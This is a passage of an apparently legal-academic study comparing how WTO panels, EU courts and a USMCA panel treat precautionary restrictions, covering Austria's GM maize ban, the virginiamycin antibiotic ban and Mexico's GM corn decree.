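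Howse and Horn object that neither the treaty nor the hormone ruling supports this restriction. Scientists often advance knowledge by criticising one step in someone else's work, and Howse and Horn think it absurd that a government should have to ignore such criticism because it is not a complete assessment. The panel worried that if Austria could disregard favourable assessments whenever it found a critic, the duty to assess risks would become a formality. The panel's suggestion of a revised assessment seems workable, since a government need not start again from nothing. Austria would have had to write down which of the committee's assumptions it rejected and what difference that made to the risk.

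The panel also made room for precaution by accepting that a government may consider how confident scientists are in their own assessment when it chooses its measure. Their confidence may be limited, for example, because the data are sparse or the methods untested. A cautious government might then be justified in restricting a product that another government, relying on the same assessment, restricted less or left alone. This goes further than the right to choose a level of protection, because it lets doubts about the science itself justify more caution.

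The concession did not justify the ban on T25 maize, because the EU had not identified any uncertainties in the committee's assessment or explained why they would warrant a total ban. To rely on the concession, a government would have to identify uncertainties in the assessment and explain why they warranted the restriction it wanted. That would be easier if the committee described its uncertainties than if it reported only that it had found no evidence of risk.

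### The four conditions of Article 5.7

The EU's other main defence was that the bans were provisional measures under Article 5.7. A government that relies on this article must meet four conditions:

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases its measure on the pertinent information that is available.
3. It seeks the additional information needed for a more objective assessment of the risk.
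4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

A government must meet every condition to be protected by the article. The Appellate Body set out this test in 1999, in *Japan – Agricultural Products II*. To keep out the codling moth, a fruit pest, Japan required exporters to prove separately for each variety of apple, cherry and other fruits that fumigation killed the moth. The United States complained that there was no scientific reason to expect results to differ between varieties.

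Japan argued that its rule was at least a valid provisional measure. It lost on the third and fourth conditions because it had not sought evidence on whether the variety of fruit affected the treatment, and had not reviewed the rule within a reasonable time. The Appellate Body held that what counts as reasonable depends on the case, including how hard the missing information is to obtain. About four years had passed since the SPS Agreement came into force, and the panel thought the information would have been relatively easy to collect.

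A second Japanese case, *Japan – Apples* (2003), concerned the first condition. Japan feared that American apples would bring in fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees, and demanded inspections and a 500-metre buffer zone around orchards growing fruit for export. Scientists had studied fire blight for about 200 years, and the evidence indicated that ripe, healthy-looking apples were very unlikely to spread it. Japan argued that uncertainty still remained.

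The Appellate Body replied that insufficient evidence differs from scientific uncertainty, and that Article 5.7 covers only insufficient evidence. Evidence is insufficient if it does not allow an adequate risk assessment, whether quantitative or qualitative. Researchers may therefore have plenty of evidence for an assessment and still be uncertain. The Appellate Body accepted that evidence could also be insufficient when many studies exist but none has given reliable results. The ruling does not support the European Commission's 2000 communication, which had extended precaution to cases where information is merely uncertain.

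In the biotech case, the panel treated Article 5.7 as a right with conditions and rejected Canada's argument that it was an exception the defending government had to prove. The complainants therefore had to show that Austria had not met the conditions. They relied on the opinions of the EU's own committee, which had assessed T25 before its approval and reviewed Austria's documents in November 2000 without changing its conclusion. The panel reasoned that if the committee could assess the risk, the evidence must have been sufficient for an assessment. The EU never denied that the committee's opinions were risk assessments, so it had few arguments left. The other eight bans also failed the condition that the evidence be insufficient for a risk assessment.

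Howse and Horn consider this reasoning mistaken because scientists usually discover the limits of their evidence by attempting an assessment. Under the panel's approach, any attempt counts as proof that the evidence was sufficient, however many gaps it reveals. Howse and Horn draw on Antonia Eliason, who noted that laboratory tests could not predict some of the effects regulators cared about most, while the large field trials that might predict them could be dangerous. But the scientists whose studies Germany cited had recommended further limited field tests, and Eliason thought this recommendation could have supported a temporary ban during those tests.

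In its second hormone ruling, in 2008, the Appellate Body accepted that new evidence can make an old assessment unreliable, which supports part of this criticism. Under that ruling, the bans on Bt-176 and MON 810 would have had a better chance, though the governments would still have had to explain why the committees were wrong to think the new evidence did not affect their conclusions. Austria would probably have lost on T25 anyway. Howse and Horn report that even Eliason thought Austria's studies contributed little.

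Another disagreement is over what should happen to a government that really lacks evidence but neglects its research. Under the cumulative approach, it can no longer rely on Article 5.7 and must meet Article 5.1, which requires a risk assessment that the lack of evidence makes impossible. Chen discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Lang to treat the duties to do research and review the measure as separate obligations. A tribunal would then order the government to do the missing work, and the ban could stay in place in the meantime.

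Chen prefers the panel's approach because she thinks the government at fault should bear the consequences of its delay, though she acknowledges that the exporter's loss is only economic, while the damage to health or nature may be irreversible. Lang's proposal would protect people better if the danger turned out to be real, but a government could neglect its research for years and still keep its ban. Under the cumulative approach, the government at least has a reason to begin the research when it adopts the ban.

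### The Biosafety Protocol

The EU also argued that the panel should read the SPS Agreement in the light of the Biosafety Protocol, which allows more room for precaution. Article 10(6) of the Protocol says that a lack of scientific certainty about the extent of possible harm "shall not prevent" a country from taking a decision to avoid or reduce that harm. A country may also change its decision when new scientific information appears. The Protocol's annex on risk assessment adds that a lack of scientific knowledge does not necessarily mean that a risk is absent or acceptable.

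The EU relied on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for interpreting treaties, and did not claim that the protocol overrode WTO law. Under Article 31(3)(c) of the convention, an interpreter must take account of relevant rules of international law "applicable in the relations between the parties". The dispute was about who "the parties" are. The panel held, in paragraphs 7.68 to 7.75 of its report, that they are all the parties to the treaty being interpreted, which here meant every WTO member. Argentina and Canada had signed the protocol but not ratified it, and the United States had not signed it. The protocol had also come into force only on 11 September 2003, shortly after the WTO set up the panel.

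The panel asked why a country would agree to a rule that let treaties it had rejected change the meaning of a treaty it had accepted. The argument is strong on the facts of this case, because none of the three complainants was bound by the protocol. The EU would have lost even if "the parties" had meant only the governments in the dispute. The panel expressly left open what it would do if all the governments in a dispute had joined another treaty and wanted it taken into account.

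The broader ruling is a bigger problem because WTO members have joined such different environmental treaties that hardly any treaty would bind them all. One WTO member that had not joined a treaty could keep it from counting as a rule that panels must consider, even if well over a hundred others had joined. Howse and Horn note that the SPS Agreement gives weight to Codex standards, which are voluntary and which some WTO members may have opposed. They also cite an earlier case about shrimp and sea turtles, where the Appellate Body used environmental treaties that not all the disputing governments had joined.

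In response to the shrimp case, the panel said that a panel may consult other treaties, as it would a dictionary, to find a word's ordinary meaning, but need not do so. It then declined to use the protocol even for this purpose, saying that the EU had not explained its relevance and that relying on it was neither necessary nor appropriate. Howse and Horn reply that the EU had explained the relevance in its written pleadings, and that the panel should have given it a fuller reason.

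A fuller reason might not have changed the outcome. The protocol could have supported the EU's argument about how much certainty a government needs. But it also requires decisions about importing GMOs for release into the environment to be based on scientifically sound risk assessments, so Austria would still have needed the assessment it lacked.

### Value judgements in risk assessment

Five scholars who worked mainly on how science and society interact sent the panel an unsolicited amicus curiae ("friend of the court") brief on 30 April 2004. Lawrence Busch, Robin Grove-White, Sheila Jasanoff, David Winickoff and Brian Wynne tried to persuade the panel that its approach to science was too simple. They argued in *Amicus Curiae Brief* (Busch, Grove-White and colleagues, 2004) that risk assessment contains value judgements from the start, because before measuring anything, assessors must decide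 which harms to look for, what to compare the product with and how much doubt to tolerate. Different societies can reasonably decide these things differently, especially where certainty is low. The scholars also suggested that panels consider appointing experts from outside the natural sciences.

T25 maize illustrates their point. An assessor can study the plant alone or together with the weedkiller that farmers will spray on it. Spraying may remove wild plants that insects and birds depend on, even if the maize itself is harmless. No experiment can determine whether an assessment of the maize should include this effect, because that depends on how much the regulator cares about farmland wildlife. Austria had complained that the assessment of T25 left it out.

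The panel accepted the brief but decided it did not need to consider it. Later writers developed the argument. *Whither Science in WTO Dispute Settlement?* (2008) criticises the panel's understanding of risk as deterministic and unsuited to new technologies about which people have little background knowledge. It argues for an approach that would give governments more room for precaution while still preventing protectionism. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2010) observes that the debate has focused on the countries restricting GMOs and largely overlooked the assessments that first allowed the products onto the market. If value judgements influence Austria's assessments, they presumably influence American and Canadian ones too.

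The reply is that trade law needs a common test, because without one governments could disguise protection for local farmers as concern for health. Course materials from the Jean Monnet Program (2025) describe the SPS rules as letting countries protect health while stopping them from misusing that right for protectionism. Values differ between countries and are hard for outsiders to check, so a tribunal that accepted any sincerely held value as a justification would struggle to tell an honest ban from a dishonest one. But it can check whether a government has evaluated the harm it says it fears.

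WTO law also has rules against discrimination, so the scientific test is not the only protection against protectionism, but those rules can be hard to enforce. In this case, Argentina argued that by failing to process applications, the EU treated imported GM crops worse than European non-GM crops. The panel rejected the claim because Argentina had not shown that the treatment was due to the crops' foreign origin rather than a perceived difference in safety. A ban on all GM maize applies equally to local and foreign maize, even in a country where almost nobody grows GM maize. An exporter challenging such a ban would have few arguments left if the panel could not ask for scientific evidence.

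*Science in the Process of Risk Regulation under the WTO Agreement* argues that the scientific test generally fits the text of the treaty and makes the system coherent. But the article also finds that some of the standards tribunals have developed seem to violate a country's right to choose its own level of protection. One is the demand for highly specific assessments even where the risk is low.

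Busch and colleagues were right that assessors make value judgements, but that does not excuse a government from assessing the harms it cares about. Austria could have done its own assessment of T25 and included the weedkiller used with it. Britain in effect did this in large field trials, whose results it published in October 2003. The GM maize in those trials was T25, and its plots had more weeds and more of several kinds of insect than the plots of conventional maize, partly because farmers treated most of the conventional maize with atrazine, a harsher weedkiller that the EU was about to withdraw. The trials came too late for Austria's original decision and did not support its fears about wildlife, but they show that a government can study the harms that its values lead it to worry about.

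### The bans after 2003

The Commission was trying to end the bans while its lawyers were defending them in Geneva. It asked EFSA to re-examine Austria's evidence, and in July 2004 EFSA concluded that the evidence was not enough to invalidate the environmental assessment of T25. EFSA reached the same conclusion about Greece's evidence on oilseed rape, as the trade news site Just Food reported. The Commission then drafted a decision requiring Austria to repeal its ban, but the ministers rejected the draft in June 2005.

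After the WTO ruling, the Austrian government had researchers review the latest evidence on MON 810 and T25 and analyse its options. IFZ's *Import bans of genetically modified maize* lists their 2006 reports. The Commission narrowed its demand to imports and processing, and the ministers again failed to agree, this time with no qualified majority for or against. The European Commission (2008) ended the deadlock in May of that year with a decision on T25, and a parallel decision dealt with MON 810. According to GMWatch's *EU says Austria has lifted GM import ban* (2008), a campaign group's collection of news reports, the decisions lifted the import bans on both maizes, but Austrian farmers still grew no GM crops.

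The exporting countries mainly wanted to sell harvested grain for food and animal feed, and the Commission's decisions met that demand. Austria kept its ban on cultivation. Judges within the EU also heard cases on some of the other bans. They applied European law and were more willing to treat precaution as a legal principle.

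## How EU courts treat precaution

The precautionary principle is clearly binding in EU law. Since 1993 the EU's founding treaty has listed it, without defining it, among the principles of environmental policy, and EU judges have extended it to measures that protect health. Two courts in Luxembourg apply it, the Court of Justice and the lower General Court, which was called the Court of First Instance until 2009. They have let the EU's own institutions restrict products on incomplete scientific evidence but have usually demanded more from national governments acting alone.

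### The case against virginiamycin

The leading judgment is the Court of First Instance's *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), in which the drug company Pfizer sued the Council, where national ministers meet. Pfizer was the world's only maker of virginiamycin, an antibiotic that European farmers had mixed into animal feed for more than thirty years. Very small doses made pigs, poultry and calves grow faster on less feed.

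Doctors did not prescribe virginiamycin, but it belongs to the streptogramins, a family of antibiotics that includes two human medicines. French doctors had long used one of them, pristinamycin. The other, Synercid, was new and did not yet have EU approval. Both were useful mainly as reserve drugs. Hospitals were seeing dangerous infections that resisted most antibiotics, and some of the bacteria had begun to resist vancomycin, the main remaining treatment, so Synercid might become the last resort.

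Denmark feared that farmers' use of virginiamycin in feed would make Synercid useless before doctors needed it. Virginiamycin kills susceptible bacteria in an animal's gut and lets resistant ones multiply. The resistant bacteria might reach people through food, or pass their resistance genes to bacteria already living in the human gut. Both drugs are streptogramins, which are so similar that bacteria that resist virginiamycin can also resist Synercid. Both sides in the case agreed that when the EU imposed its ban, there was no scientific proof of either the transfer to people or the resistance that would follow.

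Denmark banned virginiamycin in January 1998 based on a report by its state veterinary laboratory. The laboratory had found the resistance gene *satA* in bacteria from farm animals, and the same gene had turned up in bacteria infecting hospital patients in France. The laboratory thought that resistant bacteria could very probably pass from animals to people. But it acknowledged that Danish doctors did not use streptogramins, so there was no acute threat to public health yet.

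The Commission put the evidence to the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition, which advised in July 1998 that the Danish data did not justify the Danish ban. The committee said Denmark had produced no new evidence that resistance passed from animals to people. The gene was present in only a minority of the resistant animal strains but in a much larger share of the human ones, which suggested that resistance in people might have another source. In France, where farmers and doctors both used streptogramins, the farm use had not affected how well the drugs worked in people. The committee was convinced that no danger would arise in the time needed to study the question properly.

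Parts of the same opinion helped Denmark. The committee shared the general concern about a reservoir of resistance genes in farm animals and said nobody could assess the risk fully without figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people.

Denmark then submitted a new experiment in which *satA* moved between strains of bacteria in the guts of live rats. The committee dismissed it in one sentence of its minutes as adding no new information. In December 1998 the Council banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics as growth promoters, left four others on the market, and told the Commission to review the ban by the end of 2000.

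### How much evidence the EU needed

Pfizer accused the EU of pursuing "zero risk" and of acting for political reasons. The timing gave Pfizer some grounds for suspicion. Sweden had joined the EU with permission to keep its own restrictions on antibiotics in feed until the end of 1998, and the EU had to decide by then whether to adopt similar rules. The court accepted that the deadline had given the ministers an extra incentive to act, but found no evidence that it was their main reason.

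The court agreed with Pfizer that a regulator may not aim for zero risk, because nobody can prove that an additive is completely harmless. It also ruled out "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture" (English text quoted by Segnana, 2002, in *The Precautionary Principle*). It defined risk, unlike hazard, as a matter of probability. The available data must document the risk well enough to show that it is more than conjecture, but they need not prove it.

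The regulator then has to make a political decision and a scientific assessment. The political decision is how much risk society should accept, given how severe the harm would be and whether it would be reversible. The court cited the first WTO hormone ruling to support the regulator's freedom to decide this. Under paragraph 162, even a precautionary measure must rest on a scientific risk assessment as thorough as the circumstances allow, carried out by experts who are excellent, independent and transparent. If the data are too poor for a full assessment, the regulator may wait for more research or act on the data available.

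At the hearing, the Council's lawyers said that nothing in the committee's opinion could influence the Council's position. The court rejected this. The ministers did not have to follow the advice of the committee, whose members had scientific legitimacy but no democratic mandate. If they departed from it, they had to explain why, with reasons of a scientific level "at least commensurate" with the opinion's (paragraph 199). To do so, they could obtain a further opinion, use other evidence of equal weight, or draw on parts of the committee's own reasoning.

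The court reviewed the science itself much less strictly. It would not choose between competing scientific views, and would annul the ban only if the institutions had made a manifest error, misused their powers or clearly exceeded their discretion.

The court upheld the ban on that basis. The Council had relied on the committee's own concern about resistance genes, the Danish studies, and recommendations from the World Health Organization and several other bodies that growth promoters of this kind be ended or phased out. The court gave weight to the fact that resistance is practically irreversible. It also accepted preserving as many antibiotics as possible as a legitimate aim, including for the small number of patients with weak immune systems.

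The court was less convincing about the rat experiment, where it set a strict rule about expert advice and then waived it. It held that the committee's one-sentence dismissal of the experiment was not a scientific opinion because it gave no reasons, and that the national officials who had discussed the study were not an independent scientific body. The institutions should therefore normally have gone back to the committee, but the court excused them, finding that the circumstances were exceptional and that they already knew enough to judge the study.

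The court was even more lenient in a parallel judgment on bacitracin zinc, another of the four antibiotics, on which the committee had given no opinion. According to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), the institutions could ban a whole class of products used in both medicine and farming because they already had research on related antibiotics. Segnana notes the leniency but defends the court's approach, arguing that scientists should not decide how much uncertain risk a society accepts.

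Two months later, however, the same court annulled Commission decisions that had withdrawn several anti-obesity drugs from sale. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment of the Court of First Instance in Joined Cases T-74/00*, the Commission had exceeded its powers. The court also held that a change in medical consensus about whether the drugs worked, with no new data behind it, did not justify withdrawing them. It called precaution a general principle of EU law, but the principle did not make up for the lack of new evidence. In the virginiamycin case, the Council had some evidence from the gene studies and the rats.

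### What national governments had to show

Peel observes that EU judges examine claims of uncertainty much more closely when a member state invokes precaution, because a national restriction can break up the EU's common market and the government has to justify it. Her example is Denmark's rule against selling foods with added vitamins and minerals unless Danes had a nutritional need for them. In 2003 the Court of Justice accepted that a country may act before the science is certain, but ruled against Denmark because it had applied the same rule to every added vitamin and mineral, regardless of how dangerous each might be.

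Three cases about GM crops show what else governments had to prove.

The Italian case, *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia* (2003), concerned a ban that also came before the WTO panel. In August 2000 Italy suspended trade in foods made from four GM maizes. The foods had reached the market through a simplified procedure for new foods that are "substantially equivalent" to existing ones. Italy objected that they contained traces of protein from the inserted genes. But its own national health institute had found no risk to consumers, and the EU's scientific committee on food said Italy had given no detailed scientific grounds for fearing one.

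The Court of Justice held that traces of a new protein did not by themselves rule out the simplified procedure, unless existing knowledge pointed to a danger. A government could still restrict such a food without proof of harm, even when the data were too poor for a full assessment. But it needed an assessment as complete as the circumstances allowed, and could not act on supposition. These are largely the tests from the Pfizer judgment. *GM Foods, Risk, Precaution and the Internal Market*, a commentary on the ruling, raises in its subtitle the question of whether both sides won. Governments kept the right to take precautions, but Italy had no evidence that the proteins might harm anyone. An administrative court in Rome annulled the ban in 2004.

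The province of Upper Austria wanted to keep all GM crops and animals out of its territory. EU law already set common rules for releasing GMOs, so Austria had to ask the Commission for an exemption. The treaty allowed one only if a country had new scientific evidence about protecting the environment or the workplace, and faced a problem specific to that country that had arisen after the common rules were adopted. Austria relied on a study of how to create GMO-free farming areas, and pointed to the province's many small and organic farms. The European Food Safety Authority found no new evidence about the dangers of GMOs in the study, and nothing to show that Upper Austria had unusual ecosystems. The Commission refused the exemption, adding that small farms exist in every member state.

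Austria lost in the Court of First Instance in 2005 and in the Court of Justice in 2007. Invoking precaution did not help, because the treaty's conditions still applied. Austria would have needed, for example, research showing that GM crops threatened particular plants or habitats in the province in a way the EU's general assessments had missed. Its more practical concern, that organic farmers could not keep their crops free of GM pollen, was difficult to fit into a rule that required new environmental science.

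In *Fidenato* (2017), the Court of Justice considered whether precaution could relax the conditions for an emergency ban. Italy asked the Commission in April 2013 to stop cultivation of MON 810, an insect-resistant maize, and sent studies by two Italian research institutes. The Commission saw no urgency and consulted EFSA. Italy banned the maize that July without waiting for EFSA's answer. In September, EFSA reported that the studies contained no new evidence to justify emergency measures. Prosecutors charged Giorgio Fidenato, a farmer who had planted the maize anyway, and the criminal court in Udine asked the Court of Justice whether the ban was lawful.

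The regulation on GM food and feed permits emergency measures where it is "evident" that an approved product is likely to pose a serious risk. The Court of Justice held that a government could not avoid this condition by relying on the precautionary principle in general food law. It reasoned that GM products, unlike most foods, have already passed a full scientific assessment before anyone may sell them. Italy, whose emergency measures were at issue, lacked new and reliable data that clearly pointed to a serious danger.

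Denmark's studies of virginiamycin would probably have failed the test in *Fidenato*, since its own laboratory found no acute threat. The court in the Pfizer case noted that even if the Danish ban had been unlawful for lack of evidence, the EU's ban would have stood, because the Commission had made its own assessment. The same research could therefore be enough to support an EU ban but not a national one.

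EU courts have good reasons to treat national bans more strictly than EU-wide ones. An EU-wide ban does not divide the EU market, and common approval would mean little if any member state could overrule the common assessment whenever some doubt remained. But virginiamycin also had EU approval when the Council banned it, so prior approval does not fully explain the difference in treatment. The stricter treatment also assumes that a national government with a real concern can get the EU to act. That is doubtful, because the Commission had left nine national GMO bans undecided for years.

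### The titanium dioxide appeal

More recently, EU judges have also examined the work of the EU's own experts. The Commission classified titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint and many other products, as a suspected cause of cancer when inhaled as a fine powder. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025), the classification covered powders in which at least 1 per cent of the particles measured 10 micrometres or less. Manufacturers and other companies challenged the classification, and the General Court annulled it in November 2022.

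The main evidence in the case was the Heinrich study, in which rats that breathed in the powder developed lung tumours. Large amounts of almost any dust can overwhelm a rat's lungs and cause tumours, so experts at the European Chemicals Agency had to estimate how full the lungs had been. The law firm Altius' *Titanium dioxide* reports that the General Court found they had not properly considered the density of the particles. Fine particles clump together with gaps between them, so a clump takes up more room than a solid particle of the same weight. The lungs may therefore have been more overloaded than the experts calculated, which would make the tumours weaker evidence of a danger to people. The Commission made the same error because it relied on the experts' opinion.

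France and the Commission appealed. In February 2025 the court's adviser, Advocate General Ćapeta, recommended restoring the classification (Mondaq's *Titanium Dioxide*), but the Court of Justice dismissed the appeals on 1 August 2025 (Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice annuls contentious classification of titanium dioxide*). According to BKV's *Titanium dioxide classified as non-carcinogenic*, it upheld the annulment because the experts had not taken all the relevant scientific factors into account. The campaign group foodwatch calls the ruling contradictory, because the Court of Justice upheld the annulment while agreeing that the General Court had exceeded its role by questioning the experts' method (*EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*).

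The two positions are compatible in principle, because a judge can insist that experts consider a factor without telling them what value to give it. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a judge needs some scientific understanding to know that the density of clumps is relevant. The legal scholar Bailleux thinks the Court of Justice's distinctions show that it is reluctant to carry out a real review for manifest error.

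The titanium dioxide dispute was about classifying a hazard, and the Commission did not ban the pigment. But the ruling makes the virginiamycin judgment look less permissive. The Council won that case even though it had rejected its scientific committee's conclusion. On titanium dioxide, the Commission lost because it followed an expert opinion that had a gap in its reasoning.

### The EU and WTO tests compared

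| | EU institutions | EU member states | WTO members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | An assessment as thorough as circumstances allow | The same at least; some laws also require new evidence or an evident, serious risk | A risk assessment, or the conditions for a provisional measure |
| Rejecting expert advice | Reasons of equal scientific weight | Difficult once EU experts have found no risk | A minority view from a respected source can suffice |
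| Aiming for zero risk | Not allowed as a general goal | Not a sufficient reason to restrict a product | Allowed |
| How closely judges look | For manifest error | More closely; the government must justify its measure | For coherent reasoning and respectable evidence |

The EU and WTO tests are more alike than the EU's speeches about precaution suggest. Both require a risk assessment before a measure is adopted, rule out purely theoretical fears, and leave the choice of acceptable risk to governments. On T25 maize, the WTO's biotech panel wanted much the same from Austria as paragraph 199 of the Pfizer judgment requires.

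WTO law is formally more generous than EU law toward zero-risk policies, but EU judges have not applied their own rule rigidly. Peel describes a 2004 case in which the Court of Justice upheld a zero-tolerance policy for animal feed contaminated with material that might carry mad cow disease, even though the contamination was slight and probably accidental.

EU courts and WTO tribunals differ mainly in how they treat an incomplete risk assessment. EU courts let an EU institution impose a ban anyway if the threat is serious and reasonably well documented. Under WTO rules, a government in that position has to use Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement and accept its duties. WTO tribunals treat the EU somewhat as EU judges treat Austria or Italy, as one member of a shared market whose caution imposes costs on the others.

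### Would the virginiamycin ban have failed at the WTO?

The EU's defeats over hormones and GMOs suggest that it would have lost a trade dispute over this ban too. Its own committee had advised against the ban, as it had with T25 maize, and nobody had shown that the feared harm was happening. But both the evidence and the form of the ban were different in those disputes.

Because virginiamycin was a feed additive, the EU would have had to evaluate only the potential for harm, not its likelihood. The Danish research was also more specific than the cancer studies in the first hormone case, since it concerned this antibiotic, the bacteria it affected and a gene found in both animals and patients. But nobody had evaluated whether resistance from treated animals was reaching people in amounts that mattered. If the EU had defended the ban as a permanent measure under Article 5.1, it would probably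 have lost for that reason.

Article 5.7 would have suited the ban much better. The scientific committee had said that a full risk assessment was impossible without more data. Pfizer had likewise told the Commission in March 1998 that existing studies did not provide the evidence for a detailed assessment of any potential risk. Pfizer was trying to prevent a ban, but at the WTO its argument would have supported the claim that the evidence was insufficient. The Council had relied on available information, the EU had a surveillance programme to collect more, and the regulation called the ban an interim measure and set a date for reviewing it.

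An exporting country would have replied that the committee's conclusion of no immediate risk proved an assessment was possible. The biotech panel accepted a similar argument about T25 maize. But here the committee had expressly limited its conclusion to the near future and said what information was missing, whereas it had identified no such gap for the maize. On balance, the ban had a reasonable chance under Article 5.7, and a better one than any of the nine national GMO bans.

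A complaint was never likely, because the ban restricted what EU farmers could put in feed and did not exclude meat from animals raised on virginiamycin elsewhere. If one had been brought, the EU's defence under Article 5.7 would have weakened with time. The EU phased out the remaining antibiotic growth promoters at the start of 2006, and once the virginiamycin ban was part of a permanent policy, the EU would have needed the full risk assessment that its committee had been unable to make in 1998.

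## Mexico's restrictions on genetically engineered corn

On 20 December 2024 a trade panel ruled against Mexico's restrictions on GM corn, which Mexico had defended partly as a precaution. The United States had brought the complaint under the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement in 2020. It was the first food safety case under the USMCA. The USMCA takes its food safety definitions from the SPS Agreement and repeats most of that agreement's requirements, so Mexico faced much the same questions as the EU had over GM crops. Like Austria, Mexico had no risk assessment.

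### The decree

President Andrés Manuel López Obrador decreed in December 2020 that Mexico would phase out both GM corn and the weedkiller glyphosate by 2024. On 13 February 2023 he issued a revised decree that treated the uses of GM corn differently:

| Use of GM corn | Provision | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Planting in Mexico | Article 6.I | Banned |
| Dough and tortillas | Article 6.II | Banned at once; officials had to revoke existing authorisations and issue no new ones |
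| Animal feed and industrial processing into food | Articles 7 and 8 | Gradual substitution with other corn, with no deadline, and studies of health risks and food supply still to come |

The United States challenged Mexico's ban on GM corn in dough and tortillas and its plan to replace GM corn in feed and industrial food, but not the ban on planting.

Mexico is the largest foreign market for American corn. USTR's *United States Prevails in USMCA Dispute on Biotech Corn* reports exports of $4.8 billion from January to October 2024. Most of this is yellow corn, which Mexicans feed to livestock or process into products such as starch. American farmers grow GM varieties on about 90% of their corn land. Mexico's own farmers grow most of the white corn used in tortillas. The immediate ban therefore affected little of the trade, but the planned substitution threatened nearly all of it. Neither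 had yet reduced total imports. Mexico told the panel that its GM corn imports had grown since the decree and that even white corn imports rose in 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *USMCA Dispute Panel Rules Against Mexico's GMO Corn Decree* (2024).

The US government requested technical talks in March 2023 and a panel that August. Some members of Congress had pressed the matter in hearings and letters, according to *The U.S.-Mexico Genetically Engineered Corn Dispute* (Tsui, 2024), a background report for Congress. Canada joined as a third party, although it exports no corn to Mexico. The panel also accepted written views from nine non-governmental organisations.

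### Mexico's reasons

Mexico argued that because many Mexicans eat corn every day, a substance in the grain that poses little health risk in an American diet might pose a greater one in theirs. It named two kinds of contaminant: the proteins that the inserted genes produce and residues of glyphosate, a herbicide that many GM varieties can tolerate. Mexico said it had chosen to accept no risk from either.

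The International Agency for Research on Cancer classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015, while American and European regulators thought it unlikely to cause cancer. The panel did not discuss glyphosate when it applied the treaty's food safety rules. In any case, a limit on residues in all corn would have addressed the danger more directly than a ban on GM corn, since farmers can also spray glyphosate on land where they grow conventional crops.

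Many of the health studies Mexico cited also had only indirect bearing on whether eating GM corn is harmful. The Government of Mexico's *Assessment Of Articles Cited In Mexico's Initial Submission* (2024) lists these studies with the American objection to each and Mexico's reply. One study examined immune reactions in farm workers exposed to insecticides made from *Bacillus thuringiensis*, the soil bacterium whose genes make some GM corn resistant to insects. The United States objected that the study was about people who applied sprays, not people who ate GM plants. Mexico replied that the United States had misdescribed how it used the study. The study might help to identify a hazard, because the corn makes proteins that originally came from the same bacterium. But the workers inhaled the spray or got it on their skin, while consumers eat the corn, so an assessor would have to account for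 the difference in exposure.

Mexico's other main concern was native corn. Farmers in what is now Mexico domesticated corn about 9,000 years ago, and their descendants still grow dozens of native types, often from seed they have saved themselves. Unmilled imported kernels can grow if they spill from a truck or a farmer plants them, and windblown pollen can then carry their genes into native crops nearby. Mexico argued that this would harm indigenous and farming communities whose food, income and traditions depend on native corn.

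The decree also had an economic purpose. Treat (2025), in *Trade Panel Rules Against Food Sovereignty, Indigenous Rights and Biodiversity*, describes the decree as part of a programme to make Mexico more self-reliant in food and promote ecological farming. She wrote for the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, an American organisation that had filed comments in the case in support of Mexico's right to act. The panel treated the decree's references to self-sufficiency as evidence that Mexico meant to stop imports of GM corn (paragraph 306).

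### The market signal

Mexico agreed that its ban on GM corn in tortillas was an SPS measure, but denied that its plan for GM corn in animal feed was one. The SPS Agreement defines such a measure as one "applied" to protect health, and Mexico said it had not yet applied the plan. Its authorities were still approving GM corn for feed, and Mexico promised a risk assessment before any ban.

The panel rejected this argument in paragraph 111 of its final report, *Mexico — measures concerning genetically engineered corn* (2024). It read "applied" as describing the link between a measure and its health purpose, not how far officials had carried the measure out. It added in paragraph 113 that an instruction to reach a result gradually is still an instruction.

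The panel also had to decide whether the plan fell under the USMCA's food safety chapter, which covers measures that "may, directly or indirectly, affect trade". In paragraph 116 it found that the plan "sends a powerful signal to the market" that Mexico would eventually replace GM corn, and that this might discourage American exports. The lack of a timetable did not change this finding, and the growth in imports did not either, because the word "may" does not require proof that trade has fallen. The panel relied on the same kind of effect when it found in paragraphs 252 and 253 that Mexico had also broken the treaty's separate rule against import restrictions.

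Treat objects that the panel dismissed the need to show real effects on trade and then relied on speculative ones. Another objection, based on the text, is that the USMCA adopts the WTO definition, and the usual view in WTO law is that the SPS rules cover measures a government has actually applied. If a published intention is enough, a government that announces a phase-out and promises to study it first may already be in breach because it has not finished the study.

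Mexico's plan counted as an SPS measure even though it had not blocked any shipments of feed corn. That also looks odd compared with the WTO's biotech ruling, in which the panel held that the EU's halt on approvals was not itself an SPS measure, although the halt had kept GM crops off the market for years.

One reply is that trade law has long allowed complaints about measures that have not yet taken effect. In 1987 a panel under the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, examined an American tax on imported chemicals that would not apply until 1989. The panel reasoned that the rules exist partly to let businesses plan future trade. This applies to corn too, because farmers choose their seed months before they sell the crop and grain companies invest in storage and railways years ahead. Mexico's plan was also binding on its officials, unlike a minister's speech.

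This is a good reason to let an exporting country complain early, but a weaker reason to require a complete risk assessment for a restriction that the government has only begun to prepare. Mexico was in a poor position to argue this, however, because it had already decided the outcome. Article 8 of the decree provided for studies, but Article 7 required the authorities to work towards substitution whatever the studies found. If López Obrador had ordered the studies first and left the decision open, the United States would have had little to challenge besides the studies themselves.

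### What the risk assessment had to contain

The USMCA requires governments to base their measures on international standards if those standards provide the level of protection they want. Otherwise, Article 9.6.3 requires a risk assessment, "as appropriate to the circumstances". In paragraph 181, the panel accepted that Mexico could set its level of protection at zero risk and could decide for itself that no international standard achieved this. But Mexico then needed a risk assessment, and the panel said it would interpret this requirement "with some rigor" because Mexico was not following any international standard.

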